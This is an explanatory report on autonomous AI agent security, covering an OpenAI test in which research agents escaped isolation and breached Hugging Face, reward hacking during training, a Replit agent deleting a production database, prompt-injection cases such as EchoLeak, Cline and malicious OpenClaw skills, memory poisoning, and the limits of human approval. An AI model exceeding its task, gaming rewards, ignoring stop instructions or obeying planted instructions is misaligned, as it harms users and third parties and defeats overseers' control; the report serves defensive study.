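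The test was less isolated than OpenAI intended. Agents had no direct internet access, but they shared an internal service that could reach the internet. Some tasks were impossible, because the named vulnerability could not be used to obtain the flag. Of the 898 tasks, 198 (22%) had never been solved by any model, yet these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another. Agents with unsolvable tasks therefore seem to have driven much of the activity.

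ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30 to 40% of the target programs, or at least 269 tasks, cannot be exploited in the intended way. Either that estimate is too high, or models sometimes obtained the flag by another route, which OpenAI's scoring would have accepted. If models did use another route, the test rewarded the kind of shortcut that later led to the attack.

The instructions for each task clearly told agents to use only the named vulnerability and warned that any other method would fail. More general instructions to stay within bounds might still have helped. After the incident, OpenAI repeated the test with the scaffold and instructions of Codex, its coding product, which encourage an agent to stay within its task. The agents' tendency to attack outside systems fell to less than 1% of its previous level. OpenAI calls these experiments preliminary, and it changed the scaffold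 and the instructions together, so the result doesn't show how much the instructions alone helped.

Excessive access made the attack much larger. The agents found Hugging Face access tokens, which let a program act on a user's behalf, in public places. They then found further credentials on Hugging Face's servers that opened other parts of its systems. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* argues that once the agents could run commands, they advanced mainly by using exposed service credentials. It recommends familiar remedies such as least privilege and short-lived credentials, which would have limited how far the agents spread but would not have removed the unknown flaws through which they first got in.

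Persistence best explains why the agents kept looking for a way around their tasks. OpenAI had trained the research model to be highly persistent, and during the test it gave some agents far more reasoning time than its products allow. The more an agent reasoned, the more likely it was to come into contact with the other agents.

OpenAI also found that training had rewarded workarounds. It trains its models partly by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for completing a task. In one case, an agent had to recreate a program that it could test but not see. It used a flaw in the testing setup to access the original, copied it and received the reward. Developers call this reward hacking. Attempts to probe systems in this way became more common during one of the training runs that produced the research model.

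This evidence is incomplete because nobody has repeated the test with an otherwise identical model trained to give up sooner. Only about 5% of the agents in the attack ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, but we can't tell whether that model was less inclined to join without knowing how many agents ran on each model in total and how long each could work.

### Incidents elsewhere

In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests. If testers tell an agent that every machine it can reach is a practice target but leave it connected to the internet, the agent can attack a real company while following its instructions. In that situation, better isolation would do more to prevent an attack than training the agent to respect limits.

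The UK's AISI recorded unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 test runs, or about 8%, with internet access on and the models' safeguards off. Those 10 runs contained 19 such actions, an average of nearly two per run. The 8% rate applies only to these test conditions, but the results show that such actions are not limited to one accident at OpenAI.

AISI later tested GPT-6 Astra in a full simulation, where it could not harm real systems. The model carried out an attack that nobody had requested, on targets outside its task, in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra may have tried such attacks more often, or it may have tried about as often and succeeded more. The remedy depends on which explanation is right. Training could make a model less inclined to attack, but a model that has become better at attacking does more damage with the same inclination, so it needs stronger barriers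 around it.

An agent can also do damage without breaking into anything. In July 2025, a coding agent from the software company Replit deleted a customer's production database, the live copy that a working service relies on. As in the OpenAI case, the limit was clear, because the customer had told the agent not to make any changes. The agent didn't need to find a flaw, since its access already allowed it to delete the data. The best-supported cause is therefore that it had more access than it needed. Replit responded by separating the databases used for development from those in live use, which protects live data even if an agent ignores an instruction.

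### Do the tests predict ordinary use?

OpenAI says its customers do not use its models under the conditions of the July test. Its products have classifiers that block dangerous cyber work, and Codex can have a second model review risky commands before the agent runs them. In preliminary experiments, the second model would have flagged most dangerous actions in each run OpenAI checked. A customer is also unlikely to launch tens of thousands of agents at once and give them tasks that nobody has solved.

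But similar behaviour appeared in training on routine office work. In May 2026, OpenAI unintentionally gave an agent an impossible task, which was to complete a spreadsheet that referred to online files that the agent could not reach. After spending a long time looking for a solution, the agent tried to break into an internal service to get the files, but failed.

Another agent had to publish a post with a specified time on a practice social media site, but the site offered no way to set the time. The agent discovered that its browser had far more rights on the machine than it needed. It used these rights to take full control of the machine, changed the time directly and received a reward.

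Neither task was about hacking. Ordinary users can easily create the same situation, for example by sending an agent an expired link or asking for a setting that the program lacks. A sensible assistant would report the problem and stop. An agent that has learned to get around obstacles may look for another way to complete the task. The damage it can do depends on its access.

Even if the rate of unsanctioned actions falls sharply, many may still occur when agents do a great deal of work. Suppose production safeguards cut AISI's rate from 8% to 0.08%. This combines results from different tests, so it is only an illustration. If a company ran 10,000 such tasks a month, its agents would still take an unsanctioned action in about eight of them. Most might be harmless, such as reading a file the agent didn't need, but the company would have to find the harmful ones.

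Tests can also understate the risk. A test usually runs for hours or days in an environment built for it, while an agent at work may have real passwords, customer data and permission to change live systems. The Replit agent did its damage with access it had from the start. A low rate of harmful actions in an isolated test therefore does not show that the same agent is safe with broad access.

### What OpenAI changed

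OpenAI blocked ExploitGym completely on 20 July. By 23 July it believed it had stopped all work with the family of research models, but it found another version still running and shut it down on 29 July. It also stopped all training and use of the model behind the attack and models derived from it, and locked away the model's weights.

OpenAI then rebuilt the barriers around its tests. It now bars high-risk agents from reaching the internet, directly or through another service, and requires their code to run in virtual machines, which are closed-off simulated computers. Two separate layers of network controls surround these machines, so an agent that gets past one must still get past the other. These measures address the weakness that made the attack possible, and they should work regardless of why an agent tries to get out. But they depend on software that may contain unknown flaws, so OpenAI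 also plans to have its own models search the barriers for weaknesses.

OpenAI is also expanding its monitoring of agents' chains of thought to all work in which a model has tools. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a worrying sign. If they cannot confirm within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the work. Under this rule, the alert of 27 June would probably have stopped the test, since staff had already confirmed that agents caused the activity. OpenAI is still developing a system that would end a test automatically if nobody responds.

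Changing the models themselves is harder. OpenAI is adding training that discourages unauthorised access and rewards honesty about failures. It also plans to teach agents to be more cautious about messages from other agents. It admits that the line between acceptable and unacceptable shortcuts is hard to draw, because users sometimes want a clever shortcut. It also says it cannot ensure that every training task is solvable in the intended way. Agents will therefore continue to meet impossible tasks, and OpenAI has yet to show that the new training makes them stop when they do.

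OpenAI delayed reinforcement learning for its most advanced models while it made some of these changes, and restarted its largest planned run on 28 August. In September it paused training of its most capable models again after an agent got around the network restrictions during a training run. The company said it would resume only when it was confident that additional safeguards were in place.

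## How can an outsider take control of an agent that acts unsupervised?

An outsider can take control of an agent through prompt injection, by putting instructions in an email, web page or file that the agent will read. The hijacked agent then acts for the attacker with its operator's passwords and permissions, so the attacker may not need to steal any. This differs from the attack on Hugging Face, in which the agents exceeded their task without any outside prompting.

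### Why a model cannot reliably tell instructions from reading matter

Before a language model responds, the scaffold combines the operator's standing instructions, the user's request and whatever the agent has fetched, such as an email, into one text. The model receives this text as a single sequence of tokens and predicts what comes next. Developers add labels to mark where each part came from, but the labels are also tokens in that sequence. Training makes the model more likely to obey the operator's instructions but does not guarantee that it will.

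The programmer Willison named prompt injection after SQL injection, an older attack on databases (*The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, 2025). In that attack, a visitor types a database command into a web form, and a carelessly written program runs it. Programmers can prevent this by sending their own command and the visitor's entry to the database separately. A language model has no separate channel for instructions. It is useful because it follows instructions in ordinary language, and an instruction in an email can look just like one from the user.

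Willison distinguishes prompt injection from jailbreaking, in which a user tries to get a model to break its rules. A jailbreak that produces an offensive poem mostly embarrasses the model's developer, whereas a prompt injection harms the person who relies on the agent, who may have done nothing wrong.

### Three conditions and an email assistant

Willison argues that an agent can leak its user's secrets when it has access to private data, reads untrusted content, and can send information out.

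Suppose Anna, who is planning a surprise party, has an AI assistant that reads her mailbox and answers routine messages. A nosy acquaintance sends her a newsletter with a line asking the assistant for the date of the party. The assistant finds the date in another email and sends it to the acquaintance.

Anna could cut off the assistant's access to her private data by giving it a separate mailbox that receives only newsletters. It might still answer the acquaintance, but it would have no information about the party to reveal. However, it also couldn't remind her of a dentist's appointment.

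She could instead remove the untrusted content by letting the assistant read only notes she has written herself. This would block the newsletter, but also all other incoming mail. Limiting the assistant to messages from friends would be more practical but less safe, because a friend might forward the newsletter.

Or Anna could stop the assistant from sending anything out. It could still search her whole mailbox and write summaries for her, but the date would stay in the mailbox. She would have to answer her routine messages herself. She would also have to block less obvious ways for data to leave, since any request the assistant makes to a website can carry data.

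Stopping the assistant from sending data out prevents theft but not every kind of damage. If the assistant can delete messages, an instruction planted in text it reads could make it delete the caterer's invoice. An attacker can carry out this kind of sabotage on any agent that reads untrusted text and can change something.

### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant in Microsoft's office software, met all three conditions in 2025. It could draw on a company's emails, stored files, Teams chats and internal documents, according to TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit*. Researchers at Aim Labs found that a single email from an outsider could make it leak this data without the recipient clicking on anything. They called the flaw EchoLeak.

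Reddy and Gujral's *EchoLeak* describes how the attack got past several protections, including a Microsoft filter meant to detect prompt injection. Microsoft rated the flaw critical, with a severity score of 9.3 out of 10. Aim Labs had reported it in January (Willison, 2025). Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May, according to the security company Field Effect, so customers did not have to install anything. The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction* (2025) reports no evidence that anyone used the flaw maliciously.

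Willison considers EchoLeak an extended variant of an attack that researchers had already shown in a dozen products. In most of those cases, the vendor quickly closed the route through which the data had leaked. This protects the product's users, but the model remains as easy to manipulate as before, so a new feature that can send data may bring the problem back. Users can also create all three conditions themselves by connecting tools from different makers, and then no single vendor can fix the combination.

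### Coding agents and their add-ons

Coding agents are attractive targets because they run commands on developers' machines, which often store credentials for other systems. In February 2026, outsiders gained a way into users' computers through Cline, an open-source coding agent.

Cline's developers had set up Claude to sort the problem reports that anyone could file on the project's public page, and Claude could run commands on the machine that handled them. According to the company's own account, *Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026), an instruction planted in a report could have made Claude run an attacker's code. That code could then have reached the keys that Cline uses to publish new versions.

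The security researcher Adnan Khan reported this to Cline on 1 January. Cline did not act until he published the flaw on 9 February, then removed the automation within 30 minutes. It also tried to replace its keys but deleted the wrong one. On 17 February somebody used the key it should have deleted to publish an altered version of Cline's command-line program, which stayed available for about eight hours. Developers downloaded it about 4,000 times, according to LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026).

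The altered version did little harm. It installed OpenClaw, a legitimate AI agent that the users had not asked for, and Rizwan reports that nobody accessed user data. But the intruder could have used the same key to install a malicious program on the same machines. Rizwan does not explain how the intruder obtained the key, and AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680* says only that an unknown actor "reportedly" exploited the prompt injection. Cline has since stopped using long-lived publishing keys, and any future automation of this kind will have read access but will not be able to run commands.

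Attackers have spread malicious software through add-ons for OpenClaw, an AI agent that runs on its user's computer. These add-ons, called "skills", are packages of written instructions that the agent can use to learn new tasks, and people publish them on a marketplace called ClawHub. In early 2026 the company Koi Security counted 341 malicious skills there. The skills often looked clean but contained instructions for the agent to download and run a harmful program, according to The Decoder's *Malicious skills turn AI agent OpenClaw into a malware delivery system*.

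ClawHub responded by screening skills automatically and removing or marking the ones from these early campaigns. Between February and May, Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, still found five malicious skills that the screening had not blocked. OpenClaw deleted them and banned the accounts behind them. Two of the five installed programs that steal data from Macs. Another posed as a financial adviser and told the agent to recommend products through links that earned its publisher a commission. A scanner that looks for malicious programs would find nothing in such a skill, because the harm comes from the agent's advice.

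Hidden instructions seem to be common among suspicious add-ons. Ox Security, a company that sells protection against such attacks, found them in 26% of the skills it had flagged and 22% of the flagged MCP servers, which connect agents to outside tools, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find a New AI Attack Path*. None of the flagged skills ran code during installation. The percentages cover only flagged add-ons, so they don't show how many add-ons are malicious overall.

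An attacker can also tamper with an add-on without manipulating the model. On 29 October 2026, an altered version of the Claude Code extension was available for about 11 hours in the marketplace of Cursor, a code editor. Anthropic did not make this version. It was designed to give an attacker lasting remote access to the developer's computer, and it ran as soon as the editor loaded it. Help Net Security's *Claude Code extension poisoned with persistent SSH backdoor* (2026) reports that at most 5,000 users were affected. Training Claude to resist prompt injection would not have helped, because the harmful code did not depend on Claude's decisions.

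### How often do hidden instructions work?

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public contest in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 models available in late 2025. In the contest's 41 scenarios, an agent used tools, wrote code or operated a computer through its screen, and the attacker could write one piece of outside material, such as an email or a comment in a program. An attack succeeded only if the agent took a specified harmful action and gave the user no hint of it in its final answer. In one scenario, the attacker had to get the agent to mark an email about an urgent deadline as read and leave it out of its summary.

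Some attacks succeeded against each of the 13 models. The success rate was lowest against Claude Opus 4.5 (0.5%) and highest against Gemini 2.5 Pro (8.5%). Researchers from several of the companies whose models were tested, including Anthropic and OpenAI, helped write the paper, but participants did not know which model they were attacking.

These rates would be higher if attacks did not have to stay hidden. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, but only about half of those attacks also met the conditions for its final answer. But the contest also helped attackers by letting them read the agent's conversation up to that point and know exactly which action to aim for, which a real attacker would usually have to guess. Most of the models ran with their step-by-step reasoning switched off, and it is unclear how much that changed the results.

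A 0.5% success rate is less reassuring when an attacker can keep trying. If every attempt had an independent 0.5% chance, about 140 attempts would give an even chance of at least one success. Real attempts aren't independent, because some scenarios are much harder to exploit than others. Opus 4.5 withstood every attack in 24 of the 37 scenarios used in the main rounds. But successes against all the models kept rising roughly in line with the number of attempts, so participants did not run out of attacks that worked.

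The researchers also reran 2,679 successful attacks on every model. Attacks that had worked on Opus 4.5 succeeded 44 to 81% of the time on the other models, while none that had worked on the open-weight model Qwen3 VL succeeded on Opus 4.5. An attacker who finds a way past the most resistant model can therefore probably use the same method widely.

Tests of finished products can give much higher rates. Help Net Security's *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder* (2026) reports that the company Forever Security found an instruction file on a customer's computer, written to make OpenAI's Codex install a malicious package. Forever Security's software blocked the attempt. The company then tested the same approach on Codex and wrote a different attack for Claude Code.

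| Test | What counted as success | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Contest, all attempts | Harmful action that the final answer did not reveal | 0.5% (Claude Opus 4.5) to 8.5% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
| Contest, rerun of successful attacks | The same | 2.5% (Claude Opus 4.5) to 53% (Qwen3 VL) |
| Forever Security, Codex | Agent ran the attacker's program, usually a harmless stand-in | Over 90% |
| Forever Security, Claude Code | Agent redirected its messages, including the user's login token, to the researchers' server | About 50% |

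The contest rates are averages over many people's attempts, including clumsy first ones. Forever Security measured how reliably a single attack worked after its researchers had refined it. The attack also used a kind of file that coding agents are supposed to follow, because developers use such files to explain how a project works. A user whose agent encounters a well-prepared attack faces a risk closer to the one Forever Security measured. But Forever Security sells protection against these attacks, and it tested only two products.

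### Training and filters

Developers can train a model on examples of planted instructions so that it learns to ignore them. The contest results suggest that training matters more than general ability. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 had similar scores on a test of scientific knowledge, but attackers succeeded nearly twice as often against Gemini.

Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, reports that training on more attacks left agents easier to hijack. A large collection may contain mostly the same attack in different words, so its size is a poor measure of what a model can learn from it. Training can also make an agent less useful if it learns to distrust all instructions in files, because a coding agent, for example, has to follow the legitimate notes that its user's colleagues have left in a project.

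A filter checks incoming text before the agent reads it, or checks the agent's actions before they take effect. Vendors often claim that their filters stop about 95% of attacks, which Willison calls a failing grade in web application security. If a hypothetical company's agent read 10,000 emails a day and 20 of them contained an attack, a filter that caught 95% of attacks would let through about one a day. If the filter also wrongly blocked 1% of the harmless emails, the agent would miss about 100 of them a day.

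Dziemian and colleagues point out that attackers who adapt to a particular defence have defeated many published defences, including some whose reported results showed no successful attacks.

### Limiting what a hijacked agent can do

Least privilege, which means giving an agent only the access its task requires, limits the damage even when the model follows an attacker's instructions. An agent that sorts problem reports needs to read and label them, but not to run commands or share storage with the system that publishes software. Cline's sorting agent had limited rights to the project, but it could still endanger the publishing keys because it shared temporary storage with the release process. A list of an agent's permissions may therefore not show everything it can reach.

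Others made the same mistake as Cline. In August 2026, Novee Security showed that text planted in public problem reports could make coding agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI act against the projects they worked on. The three companies fixed the flaws, but more than 100 public projects had similar settings, according to SC Media's *AI coding tools vulnerable to malicious GitHub issues*. Novee advises projects to limit what their agents' access keys allow.

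Least privilege also helps against add-ons that bypass the model. The tampered Claude Code extension could use its remote access only if the computer accepted remote logins. According to Cursor, turning on remote logins on most Macs and Windows machines required administrator rights, which the extension did not have.

Restricting an agent's access also limits the work it can do. An agent that can only read problem reports can't fix the problems, so somebody has to give it wider access or do the rest by hand. Companies may therefore start with narrow permissions and widen them each time the agent gets stuck, until it can reach nearly everything.

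A more ambitious defence keeps untrusted text from choosing the agent's actions. Suppose Anna asks her assistant to send her friend Ben the address in a restaurant's confirmation email. Before opening the email, the system fixes the steps: find the message, copy the address and send it to Ben. A separate model with no tools then reads the email and may return only an address. A line planted in the email can't add a step or change the recipient, because the system has already fixed both. The planted line could still supply a false address and send Ben to the wrong restaurant.

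This design rules out requests whose steps depend on the text. If Anna says, "Do whatever Ben asks in his last email," the system can't set the steps before reading that email. Many coding tasks have the same difficulty, because an agent has to read a problem report to decide what to change. Willison considers one such design, CaMeL, promising. But he notes that these approaches are for developers who build a whole application and don't help users who combine tools themselves. He advises those users never to bring all three conditions together.

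Chu's review of 116 papers, *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026), gives some support to designs of this kind. Chu traced every attack on agents' use of tools to misplaced trust, in which the agent treats outside material as if it came from someone entitled to give orders. Chu classified the papers alone, so another reader might have sorted some differently. Nie and colleagues likewise conclude from their review of security agents that researchers have built agents that can act but have not yet put firm limits on their authority.

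### From a suggestion to an executed command

The effect of a hidden instruction depends on whether a person can review the model's output before it is acted on. If Anna's assistant only drafts replies, the planted line in the newsletter produces a strange draft that tells an acquaintance about the party, and Anna can delete it. If the assistant makes the same mistake but sends replies by itself, the acquaintance learns the date before Anna sees the message.

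Adrien Merveille, technical director of the security company Check Point in France, described a more serious case in *Une phrase cachée dans un mail suffit à manipuler une IA*, an article on the French website Clubic. A company used agents to search its security logs for signs of an attack. Intruders planted an instruction in the logs to stop recording their activity for a while, and an agent obeyed. A later message told it to resume. A person who read the same instruction in a log would probably have taken it as evidence of an intruder. The article gives the case second-hand and does not name the company.

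Developers are nevertheless giving agents more freedom to act. Willison reported that in 2026 Anthropic made "auto mode", in which Claude Code asks for approval less often, the default on several of its plans. Asking for approval can stop a hijacked agent only if the person reviewing the request recognises that something is wrong.

An attacker can also exploit an agent's lasting memory by planting a false fact or an instruction in material the agent reads. The agent stores it and can act on it weeks later in an unrelated task. Someone supervising that later task would see nothing suspicious in what the agent is reading at the time. Researchers call this memory poisoning. They have demonstrated it more often than attackers have used it, according to IT Pro's *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?*. In one experiment that Chu cites, researchers planted false memories with a 98.2% success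 rate. None of the benchmarks in Chu's survey tests attacks that span several sessions, and the 2026 contest gave each attack only one turn.

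## What does human checking catch, and what does it miss?

Human reviewers catch many of an AI system's mistakes when they have time and a way to test each result, but far fewer when they have to approve a long series of routine actions. An agent that acts every 10 seconds for an eight-hour day takes 2,880 actions. A reviewer who spends 30 seconds on each needs 24 hours, so a single agent would occupy three people full-time.

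In practice, people decide faster. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), people without a software background supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Participants who had to approve every action spent about 8 seconds on each. At that pace, one person could get through 2,880 actions in a little over six hours. But even with only 18 decisions to make, these participants blocked only about 60% of the actions that went beyond the assigned task.

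### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily and discount evidence against it. According to *Trusting the Tool* (2026), people with this bias follow wrong advice and miss problems that the machine did not flag. For example, a reviewer may accept an agent's mistaken claim that a flaw is critical, or check only the files the agent listed and miss a flaw in another file.

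The bias grows when disagreeing takes effort. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI system's suggestions. They corrected fewer wrong suggestions when correcting them took extra work or when they viewed AI favourably. An agent's user is in a similar position, because approving a request takes one click, while refusing it may mean doing the job by hand.

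Experts seem less prone to automation bias in their own field. In *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025), nine studies found the bias and four did not. Many of the nine tested online workers with no stake in the task, while all four others tested experts on tasks from their own field. However, *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* cites a finding that dermatologists became less accurate when they saw an AI's wrong answer.

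Asking the AI to explain itself can make people trust it even more. Explanations help when checking the answer is easier than solving the problem alone. Having people decide before they see the AI's recommendation also helps. For instance, someone reviewing a flaw could rate its severity before looking at the model's rating.

### How often users approve requests or switch approval off

For a long time, Claude Code asked for permission by default before it ran commands or changed files. Users accepted 93% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the figure at 97%. A high approval rate does not prove that users are careless, since most commands are harmless. By contrast, users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented for approval. A plan is easier to compare with one's goal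 than a single command is, though users may also reject a plan because they prefer another approach.

For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners about these decisions and surveyed another 115. Further usage data from Anthropic, reported by The Decoder and Resilient Cyber, show people handing over more control as they gain experience.

| Behaviour | Share | Source |
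|---|---|---|
| Interactive Claude Code sessions that start with approval switched off | 25% | Anthropic |
| Users who have switched approval off or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands | 62% | Anthropic |
| Sessions in which new users approve everything automatically | About 20% | The Decoder |
| The same, for users with about 750 sessions | Over 40% | Resilient Cyber |
| Practitioners who say they read requests carefully | 47.7% | Salerno and colleagues |
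| Practitioners who say they approve by default | 20.6% | Salerno and colleagues |
| Practitioners who say they have become less careful over time | 33.6% | Salerno and colleagues |

Researchers call this decline in attention "approval fatigue". One practitioner whom Salerno and colleagues interviewed worried about permissions at first but stopped caring after many similar requests. The survey figures probably understate the problem, because people tend to overestimate how careful they are.

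Anthropic ran a coding study with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic then gave the same commands to auto mode, in which a model reviews the agent's actions in place of the user. Auto mode blocked 937 of them (89%). The testers caught only six that auto mode missed, so using both would have stopped 943.

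Anthropic sells auto mode, so it has a commercial interest in the results. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a developer whose files are at risk, but they knew they were being evaluated, which should have made them more careful. Yan's participants did better, perhaps because they saw few requests and read a plain description of each. Some of the actions they let through were mild, such as adding $12 travel insurance to a trip, and the participants may have wanted them.

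Even an attentive user can't judge a request that doesn't show its effect. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of trouble with agents' handling of files and found that weak user review had contributed to 105. In 80 of them, the user had let the agent act without asking for approval. In 31, the request did not make clear what the command would do. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it lets any code in the script run.

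### What experts catch in AI-found vulnerabilities

Review is more reliable when specialists examine a finished result. Carlini and colleagues report that contractors who checked the 198 severity ratings by Mythos Preview mentioned earlier agreed exactly with the model in 89% of cases and were within one level of it in 98%. If the contractors saw the model's rating before choosing their own, automation bias could have raised the agreement.

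Maintainers have agreed with the model's severity ratings much less often. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* reports figures that the security company Echo compiled for 27 published flaws. Independent scorers and the affected maintainers changed the model's rating for 14 of them, lowering 13. They kept only one of the model's eight "critical" ratings.

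When human reviewers disagree with a model about how severe a flaw is, the reason is often something that the code does not show. Mythos Preview rated a flaw in Temporal Server, which runs companies' automated workflows, as critical. The maintainers rated it low because an attacker would already need a privileged internal credential to use it. The model also rated a flaw in the storage program MinIO as critical, while an outside security firm rated it high and the maintainers rated it medium. The outside firm corrected part of the error, but the maintainers knew more about how people use the program.

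Reviewers also remove false reports. By 2 November 2026, outside firms had examined 6,376 of the 37,966 candidate flaws found by Anthropic's models, according to Anthropic's disclosure dashboard (2026). They confirmed 94.2% and rejected the other 367. Echo, commenting on an earlier count, warned that the reviewed flaws were probably not a random sample, so the remaining candidates may include a higher share of false reports.

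This care takes time, and fewer than 1,900 of the roughly 6,000 confirmed flaws had reached maintainers through the outside firms. Some of the others may be duplicates, but Anthropic says it and its partners are holding back many confirmed flaws because they lack the capacity to report them.

### Why some answers are cheap to check

Checking is easy when a reviewer can test the answer. You can find out whether a key opens a door by trying it in the lock, but you need to know your neighbour to decide whether they should have a copy.

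A tool such as AddressSanitizer can confirm a memory error. Carlini and colleagues had encountered no false alarms in their FFmpeg search when they published their account.

To judge how severe a flaw is, the reviewer has to work out who can reach the faulty code, what access they need and what they could gain. Asking the model again doesn't settle the matter. *AI code security with Claude Mythos Preview*, from the security company Tenable, reports that the same prompt produced different severity rankings in the company's tests.

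Permission requests are similarly hard to judge, because whether an action is acceptable depends on what the user meant. In an earlier test of auto mode, the reviewing model missed 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had overreached. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the model identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed. For instance, a request to "clean up" a proposed code change does not authorise the agent to overwrite the project's shared history. Anthropic therefore does not consider auto mode a replacement for careful human review of high-stakes systems.

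### Choosing what a person has to approve

Many commercial agents give users a poor choice between constant permission requests and an automated reviewer they can barely control, according to *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026). There are several ways to use human attention more selectively.

Human approval can be limited to actions that are hard to reverse or that affect the outside world, such as deleting a database or sending an email. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a design in which fixed rules block the most dangerous actions and allow low-risk ones, and a person decides the rest. If 1% of the 2,880 daily actions needed approval, the reviewer would get about 29 requests a day and, at 30 seconds each, could finish them in under 15 minutes. The evidence for this approach is indirect. Anthropic's testers did better when they had seen fewer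 requests, and in a survey by Salerno and colleagues, 76.6% of practitioners said they were more careful with requests to write, delete or gain extra rights.

The sorting has to be right, however. Yan had a model sort an agent's tools by their consequences, then simulated a ban on each type of action. Because of sorting errors, the bans missed 14% of the tools they should have covered.

Limits fixed in advance reduce requests further. An agent can work freely inside a sandbox, a closed-off environment, and ask permission only to go beyond it. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites Anthropic's figure that this cut Claude Code's requests by 84%. That is good evidence of fewer interruptions, but not of less harm. A sandbox works only if somebody sets it up correctly, as OpenAI's July test showed, and an agent can still overreach inside it. One practitioner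 gave an agent access to a whole workspace so that it could change one project, and it changed others too.

Users can also write rules, but they often choose to be asked each time instead of deciding in advance. One group in Yan's experiment chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for four types of action, such as spending money. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, then approved two thirds of the overreaching actions they were asked about. This group blocked only about 40% of all overreaching actions, compared with about 60% for people who had to review every action. The comparison is not fully randomised, because Yan later recruited extra people for this group alone. The "never" rules, however, stopped all 31 overreaching actions they covered.

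Giving the agent its own account makes such limits easier to enforce. The account can have narrower access than the user's, its name in the records shows which actions the agent took, and an administrator can suspend it without locking the user out. This is a form of least privilege, so its effect is also unmeasured.

Logs let a person check the agent's work afterwards without slowing it down. A reviewer who reads a random 5% of the 2,880 actions needs 72 minutes. That should reveal a mistake the agent makes all day, but if the agent takes only one harmful action, the sample has just a 5% chance of including it. Among the practitioners surveyed, 57.9% wanted lasting records, but 42.1% said they sometimes skipped or shortened their review of the agent's reasoning. There is therefore better evidence that practitioners want logs than there is of the logs' effect. The agent must also be prevented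 from altering the logs.

Finally, people need a way to stop the agent and undo its work. Yan describes a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from her inbox anyway and did not stop when she told it to. A reliable stop therefore has to work from outside the agent, for example by ending its process or cutting off its access. In the survey, 69.2% of practitioners said they interrupted or redirected agents, but they can do so only while they are watching.

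Undoing a change is often easier than catching it in time. Claude Code's auto mode lets the agent edit files within a project without review because developers normally keep earlier versions and can inspect each change. If the agent publishes a secret, restoring an earlier version won't make it private again, so human review is more useful for that kind of action.

### When attacks move faster than people

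Human approval can also be too slow for defence. In July 2026, agents that started on one Hugging Face server took control of several groups of machines in less than 13 hours. Suppose a company's security system detects a similar intrusion at 2 a.m. but needs permission to disconnect the affected computer. If the person responsible doesn't see the request until 8 a.m., the intruder has six more hours. Even during a ten-minute wait, an agent that acts every 10 seconds can take 60 more actions.

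The security system could instead act at once, but only in ways that a person can reverse. It might disconnect the computer, suspend an account or hold outgoing messages until someone has reviewed the evidence. It would still need approval to wipe a disk or delete an account. Reversibility matters because some alerts are wrong. If 80% of alerts are correct, as one vendor claims for its own system, one in five automatic disconnections would hit a harmless machine. Someone can reconnect that machine in minutes, but wiped data may be gone for good.

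Reversible measures can still do lasting harm. Reconnecting a hospital's computer doesn't make up for treatment delayed while it was offline, and an attacker might trigger false alarms to shut a business down. The operator therefore has to decide beforehand which machines the system may disconnect and for how long, and somebody has to review each disconnection soon afterwards.

Claude Code already has a small-scale version of this safeguard. If auto mode blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session, it hands the decisions back to the user. If no user is present, it ends the process instead, according to Anthropic. The developer may lose some unfinished work but can start the job again.

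## Who is responsible for what an autonomous system does, and what does the law require?

A person who uses an AI agent to break into a company commits a crime. The law is much less clear when an agent breaks in without being told to. The victim may have to prove that whoever built or ran the agent was careless. Most new AI rules require companies to report incidents to the authorities, not to compensate victims.

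### Whose intent counts?

The main US law against hacking, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, covers people who "intentionally" access a computer without permission. Weil, in *Who should be responsible for OpenAI's hack of Hugging Face?*, compares an agent with an employee. If an OpenAI employee had broken into Hugging Face to cheat on an internal exercise, OpenAI would have been liable even if it had hired, trained and instructed that person carefully. An agent is neither an employee nor a legal person, so the rule that makes employers liable does not apply, and a prosecutor has to show that a human intended the unauthorized access.

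Schneier asks why nobody has charged OpenAI, and how the case differs from the Morris worm, another experiment that escaped. In 1988 the student Robert Morris released a program that spread across the early internet and disabled thousands of computers. A jury convicted him under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, and an appeals court held that prosecutors did not have to prove he meant to cause damage. But Morris deliberately released a program designed to enter other people's computers, whereas OpenAI tried and failed to keep its agents inside a test.

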